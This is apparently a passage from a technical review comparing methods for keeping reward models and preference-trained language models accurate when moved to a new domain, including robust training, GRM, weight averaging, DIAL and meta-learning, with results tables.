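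It is unclear whether the likelihood term also helps in a new domain. It raises the probability of preferred outputs from the source domain, and in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, imitating a fixed set of examples made models forget more of their other abilities. ORPO, which also combines a likelihood term with a preference term, scored below both SFT and DPO on news with Llama but above both with OLMo. Wen and colleagues used RPO to train a model to retrieve documents, but they highlight comparisons between ways of choosing the rejected documents, which provide little evidence about the value of the likelihood term.

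*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tests the reverse, whether adding a ranking term improves a likelihood loss. It uses RRHF, which trains a model to imitate the best of several outputs and penalises it for making a worse output more likely than a better one. On difficult arithmetic problems, the ranking term raised the share solved at the first attempt by at most 1.1% over imitation alone, and the share solved in at least one of eight attempts by at most 1.5%. These are the best results from several weights for the ranking term, so chance may have inflated them.

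The paper reports that adding a ranking loss affected scores on out-of-distribution questions, but the scores did not rise steadily as the loss was given more weight. The model ranked its own outputs, and its judgements agreed only weakly with a stronger judge's, so better rankings might have helped more. The experiment did not include a model trained on the ranking loss alone.

### A ranking loss plus a pairwise loss

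A limited search found no controlled experiment that trained one policy with both a loss on whole rankings and a pairwise preference loss, which would be the most direct test. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares a ranked objective with DPO but doesn't combine them, and *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) compares pairwise and ranking losses used separately. It is therefore an open question whether combining the two losses beats using the better one alone, on familiar data or in a new domain.

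The other combinations are only indirect evidence, because their second objective adds something the first lacks. Ratings show how good a response is, HAF-RM's DPO term trains individual tokens, and SRPO teaches the model to revise. Pairs taken from a ranking, by contrast, add no information to the ranking.

The two losses may also train the model in nearly the same way. For the three summaries of the post about the flatmate, an equal mixture of Plackett–Luce and the loss on all pairs would change the scores of A, C and B by +0.36, +0.01 and −0.37. Either loss alone would change the scores in almost the same direction. The two losses differ more on longer lists, so a mixture might matter more for those.

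Combining the objectives would offer more if the pairs and rankings came from different sources, such as human choices added to an AI judge's rankings. Each single-objective model would then need to train on both sets of labels. Researchers could split the rankings into pairs for the pairwise model and treat each human choice as a ranking of two for the ranking model. Otherwise, the combined model could again score higher because it had more data.

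## What reduces the drop when the new domain has no preference labels?

A developer may have thousands of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts but none between summaries of news articles. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, mixed-domain SFT and pseudo-labelling raised news scores, but these methods need example outputs from the new domain or a stronger model to write them. Other methods change how a model learns from the source-domain preferences. Some of these need no data from the new domain, while others need unlabelled prompts and responses or example answers from it.

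### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the comparisons, so a reward model can do badly on a rare kind of prompt at little cost. If that kind is common in the new domain, its accuracy falls. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead minimise the loss under the least favourable distribution within a set distance of the training data:

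$$\min_{r}\;\max_{D':\,d(D',D)\le\rho}\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

D is the training distribution, and d is the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The number ρ sets how large a shift the model should withstand. Mandal and colleagues train the policy similarly, maximising its KL-penalised reward under the worst-case distribution, and they apply the same idea to the DPO loss.

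The algorithm changes the weights of the comparisons in each batch. Suppose a batch has four comparisons with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5. Each normally has a weight of 0.25, which gives an average loss of 0.70. To get the worst case with ρ at 0.2, the algorithm moves 0.2 of the total weight from the easiest comparison to the hardest. Their weights become 0.05 and 0.45, and the weighted average loss rises to 0.96. With ρ at 1, the model learns only from the hardest comparison in the batch.

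The method needs no data from the new domain, but it can only put more weight on comparisons already in the training set. If that set contains a few news articles among the Reddit posts, training can prepare the model for a domain with more news articles, but not for a kind of prompt that the set lacks. Mandal and colleagues prove that, for a linear reward function, the algorithm comes close to the lowest possible worst-case loss. That loss may still be high, and the real shift may be larger than ρ.

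They trained Gemma-2B reward models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
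| ρ = 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

With ρ at 0.2, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on reasoning, fell by 2.5 on hard chat and stayed the same on safety. The average rose by 0.6 points, about one standard error. With Mistral-7B, the robust reward model averaged 78.8%, slightly below the standard model's 79.3%, despite a gain of 3.1 points on reasoning.

The paper's highlighted gain of 23.4 points on one group of reasoning problems comes from a single run with ρ at 0.4. Over five runs, that setting lowered the reasoning score by almost 15 points on average. Large values of ρ make training unstable, perhaps because many of the comparisons with the highest loss are mislabelled.

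DPO benefited more. Mandal and colleagues tested each policy on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons and on two outside sets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Model and training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, standard DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-2B, ρ = 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-2B, ρ = 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemma-2B, ρ = 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
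| Mistral-7B, standard DPO | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B, ρ = 0.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| Mistral-7B, ρ = 0.8 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-7B, ρ = 1.0 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

With Mistral and ρ = 0.4, robust DPO gained 5.1 and 4.4 points on the two out-of-distribution sets and 2.0 points on in-distribution data. A method that gives up average performance to protect against the worst case would normally lose a little in-distribution, so the gain suggests that the extra weight on hard comparisons helped at least partly by making DPO learn more from the same data.

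With Gemma, robust PPO did best with ρ at 0.1, scoring 1.2 points higher than standard PPO on HHH-Alignment and 1.7 points higher on MT-Bench. With the other settings, it scored slightly lower than standard PPO on MT-Bench. With Mistral, the MT-Bench score was much higher with robust PPO (57.8%) than with standard PPO (31.3%), but the standard PPO model scored far below chance, so its training had probably failed.

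The best value of ρ was 0.1 for PPO, about 0.2 for reward models and 0.4 to 0.8 for DPO. A developer without labels from the target domain has no direct way to find the best value.

### Preserving what the base model knows

The scoring layer of a reward model starts with random weights. Early in training, it sends back nearly arbitrary corrections, which can damage the internal representation that the language model built up from a wide range of text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this. Their reward model is GRM, which the previous section compared with training on ratings. Like HAF-RM, it keeps the next-word layer and trains it alongside the scoring layer:

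$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_R\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is a variant of the SFT loss on the preferred response. Both layers read the same hidden states, the model's internal numerical representation of a text, so these have to remain useful for writing as well as for scoring. Yang and colleagues also tried a DPO loss as the second term. They derive both versions from a reward model that has to fit the comparisons while an adversarial policy searches for outputs that the reward model overrates. This derivation motivates GRM but doesn't guarantee that it works, because the derivation ties the policy to the reward function, while GRM gives each its own output layer.

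GRM's experiments show which version of the second loss matters and how its effect depends on the amount of data. All the models use Gemma-2B and comparisons from Unified-Feedback.

| Reward model | HHH, 40,000 comparisons | HHH, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model frozen, new layer only | 68.6 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| Standard | 70.3 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
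| GRM with DPO loss | 71.6 | 79.2 | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| GRM with SFT loss | 78.7 | 79.8 | 73.0 | 73.4 |

Freezing the base model keeps its representation unchanged but gave the worst results, so the representation has to change. The SFT loss worked much better than the DPO loss on the smaller dataset. With the SFT loss, a reward model trained on 40,000 comparisons was more accurate on both out-of-distribution sets than a standard one trained on 400,000, though 0.6 points less accurate on in-distribution data. Two simpler changes to the reward loss, a required margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and a penalty on overconfidence, gave smaller and less consistent gains.

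*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, whose own method comes below, reports worse results from the same idea. In three of its four tests, a reward model trained with an added SFT loss on the preferred responses was less accurate on the target domain than one trained on the comparisons alone. These tests used at most 20,000 labelled comparisons, and one used only ten. The team may have tuned this model less carefully because it was a competitor to their own method, but GRM's gains clearly don't carry over to every dataset.

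### Averaging several reward models

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons with different settings make partly different mistakes. One might overrate long summaries, while the other might overrate summaries with lists. An ensemble, such as the three reward models in the previous section, scores each output with all of its models and combines the scores, usually by taking the average or the minimum.

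Weight averaging combines the models themselves. If M reward models start from the same pretrained model and end with weights φ₁ to φ_M, the combined model has the weights

$$\bar\phi=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m$$

and gives its score in a single pass. Training still costs M times as much, but using the result costs no more than using one reward model. The method, called WARM, comes from Ramé and colleagues. As Mandal and colleagues summarise that work, the averaged model did better on out-of-distribution data than an ensemble of predictions.

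Averaging can cancel mistakes that differ between models, but not mistakes they share, such as a preference for length learned from the same annotators. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other improved reward models on comparisons that favoured a bias, and all three scored biased responses higher than unbiased ones. Under PPO, the share of biased outputs rose with all three, much faster with WARM than with the others. Best-of-N sampling also chose biased outputs more often as N increased.

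### Making the two domains look alike

Unlabelled text from a new domain is often easy to get. A developer could collect news articles and have a model summarise them without asking anyone to compare the summaries. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* proposes DIAL, a method that uses such text to make the reward model's internal representations of the new domain more similar to those of the labelled domain.

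DIAL adds a small network, the critic, which reads the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and response and returns a number. The critic learns to make its average output as different as possible for the two domains. The reward model learns to make that difference small while also fitting the source-domain comparisons:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\Big[\mathcal{L}_R(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\max_{\psi}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d_\psi(h_\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d_\psi(h_\theta)]\big)\Big]$$

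Here h_θ is the representation, d_ψ is the critic's output, φ denotes the scoring layer's weights, and λ scales the second loss. A further penalty limits how steeply the critic's output can change. With this limit, the largest possible difference between the critic's average outputs on the two domains estimates the Wasserstein distance W₁, the average distance that the points of one domain would have to move to match those of the other. If the critic can't distinguish Reddit summaries from news summaries, a rule that separates good summaries from bad ones on Reddit is more likely to work on news.

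The paper supports this with a bound on the error in the target domain:

$$\text{error}_{\text{target}}\;\le\;\text{error}_{\text{source}}+\frac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar texts. The bound assumes that one true reward function applies in both domains, so it doesn't cover a preference shift.

Aligning the representations also does not guarantee that good target responses line up with good source responses. Suppose the model places good source responses at 1 and bad ones at 0, but good target responses at 0 and bad ones at 1. The two sets of points are identical, so the critic measures no difference, yet the model gets every target comparison wrong. The paper acknowledges this risk and suggests more varied target data as a safeguard.

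Experiments with Gemma-2B covered four kinds of transfer:

- *Language.* The source was English answers from three Reddit forums, and the targets were machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese.
- *Style.* The source was forum posts that a model had rewritten in formal English, and the target was posts in their original form.
- *Few labels.* The source was ten labelled safety comparisons, and the target was 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same dataset.
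- *Length and difficulty.* The source was fragments of student essays, of 10 to 100 words, and the target was complete essays of 200 to 600 words.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the first three and rank correlation with human marks for the last. The untrained model is Gemma-2B prompted to choose or rate responses.

| Training | Language | Style | Few labels | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
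| Untrained model | 56.1 | 55.3 | 62.9 | 0.394 |
| Source labels | 62.1 | 67.1 | 84.5 | 0.508 |
| Source labels and SFT loss | 60.9 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 0.562 |
| Source labels and next-word prediction on target text | 61.7 | 64.7 | 73.3 | 0.558 |
| DIAL | 66.1 | 70.3 | 92.0 | 0.556 |
| Target labels | 65.9 | 72.7 | 99.9 | 0.855 |

In the language test, DIAL did as well as a reward model trained on labelled comparisons in the target language. Unlabelled text alone was not enough. Training the model to predict the next word of the same target text lowered accuracy in the first three tests.

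The benefit was smallest where the domains differed most. The language and style tests used translated or rewritten versions of the same kind of forum material, and the test with ten labels involved no change of domain. Only the essays were a different sort of text from the source data. On the essays, DIAL closed about a seventh of the gap between source labels and target labels, and the SFT loss closed slightly more. DIAL was slightly ahead on linear correlation, at 0.577 compared with 0.567 for the SFT loss.

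An artificial task shows how unlabelled data can keep a reward model from learning a rule that fails in the new domain. The model has to pick the odd one out of five foods, such as the carrot in a list with four fruits. A model trained only on fruit lists can succeed by learning "choose whatever isn't a fruit", but that rule can't pick out the sauce in a list with four vegetables. Across 20 combinations of source and target foods, training on the source alone averaged 31.8% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. DIAL raised the average to 55.9% without target labels, and improved accuracy on every combination.

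DIAL can also treat the policy's latest outputs as the new domain. In a small PPO experiment, DIAL realigned the reward model after each pass through the training prompts, using new unlabelled responses. The task was to answer harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a Python process, and refuse harmful ones. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts, but the paper plots these results without giving numbers.

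### A reward model trained to train policies

An earlier method, from *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024), uses *meta-learning*, which means training on many tasks to do well on a new one. It evaluates a reward model by the resulting policy rather than by the reward model's own scores. The method needs preference labels in several source domains, but only example answers in the target domain.

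Training has two levels. At the inner level, a policy for domain T learns from that domain's example answers, and answers with higher rewards count for more:

$$\theta_T^{*}(\phi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_T}\big[e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

With β at 1, an answer with a reward of 1 counts 2.72 times as much as one with a reward of 0. At the outer level, the reward model changes so that the resulting policies give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones, averaged over the source domains:

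$$\min_{\phi}\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_{\theta_T^{*}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\theta_T^{*}}(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

For a new domain, the reward model stays fixed and weights that domain's example answers while a new policy learns from them.

Jia tested this on two tasks with Flan-T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. The first was to complete Amazon reviews positively, training on three product categories and testing on the fourth. The second was to answer questions from 18 Reddit forums, with three held out at a time. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability per token. It was 0.86 on held-out reviews and 0.75 on held-out forums, compared with more than 0.9 in training on both tasks. SFT, PPO and DPO all scored lower, but the paper shows their accuracies only as curves.

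GPT-4 also compared the policies' answers with the answers that forum users had preferred. These are averages over the 18 held-out forums:

| Method | Preference labels | Example answers used after the reward model is trained | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | None | – | 17.9% |
| SFT | None | – | 55.1% |
| DPO | Source forums | – | 56.6% |
| PPO | Source forums | Source forums | 56.8% |
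| PPO | Source forums | Target forums | 60.3% |
| Meta-learning | Source forums | Target forums | 66.9% |

Meta-learning had the highest win rate on every forum. The fairest comparison is with PPO with example answers from the target forums, which meta-learning beat by 6.6 points. Most of the improvement over the pretrained model came from SFT, which used example answers from both source and target forums.

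The accuracies of 0.86 and 0.75 may be slightly too high. Jia selected the reward model by its accuracy on "the evaluation sets", a term the paper also uses for the held-out domains. If the term means the same sets in both places, target-domain labels influenced which model was selected.

### Wider and cleaner preference data

A developer could collect comparisons from more domains, or remove unsuitable ones, instead of changing the training method. Jia's baselines suggest that training on many domains helps little by itself. DPO learned from preferences in 15 forums and PPO used a reward model trained on the same 15, but their win rates on new forums were less than 2 points above SFT. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, using ten times as many comparisons from the same collection helped less on the outside sets than adding the SFT loss did.

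Mandal and colleagues retrained standard reward models after removing one part of Unified-Feedback at a time, which gives some evidence about which comparisons matter.

| Training data | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 76.5 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Without HH-RLHF, first result | 74.3 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| Without HH-RLHF, second result | 75.5 | 79.6 | 73.6 |
| Without Chatbot Arena conversations | 76.1 | 83.8 | 73.1 |

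Removing HH-RLHF lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment by about 4 to 5 points and raised it on MT-Bench by 1 to 3. HH-RLHF concerns helpfulness and harmlessness, two of the three qualities that HHH-Alignment tests, so the data's relevance seems to matter more than the number of sources. Removing the Chatbot Arena conversations made almost no difference. The two results without HH-RLHF differ by up to 2.2 points, so small changes in this table are weak evidence.

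None of these comparisons tests the effect of cleaner labels alone. To test that, researchers would correct or remove doubtful labels while keeping the prompts and the number of preference comparisons the same.

### Costs and losses on the source domain

The remedies require different things of a developer, and some can make the model worse on the domain it already handles.

| Remedy | Needed from the new domain | Extra work | Source-domain score |
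|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | Nothing | New weights for each batch, and a value of ρ to choose | Higher for DPO, but lower for reward models when ρ is large |
| GRM | Nothing | A second loss on the same data | Up 1.1 to 2.7 points with the SFT loss |
| Weight averaging | Nothing | Several reward models to train, one to run | – |
| DIAL | Prompts and responses | A critic that trains against the reward model | Not reported |
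| Meta-learning | Example answers | 50 to 200 policy updates for each reward-model update, and a new policy for each domain | Not reported |

GRM is the easiest to add because it needs no new data or extra models. DIAL runs took less than 24 hours on a single graphics processor, but adversarial training can be unstable. Mandal and colleagues took six hours on eight processors to train a reward model, and they don't say how much of that time the reweighting added.

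Robust training without the Chatbot Arena conversations caused the clearest loss on the source domain. Raising ρ to 0.6 lowered the reward model's accuracy from 76.1% to 71.0% there, and from 83.8% to 76.4% on HHH-Alignment, the shifted data that robust training is meant to help with.

The gains in these studies can't be ranked. DIAL's tests use forum answers and essays, and Jia's main results are win rates judged by GPT-4. Even the two studies that share a base model, a source of training data and both outside test sets report different baseline scores. On HHH-Alignment, a standard reward model trained on 400,000 comparisons scored 73.4% in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 83.3% in Mandal and colleagues', a difference larger than GRM's whole gain.
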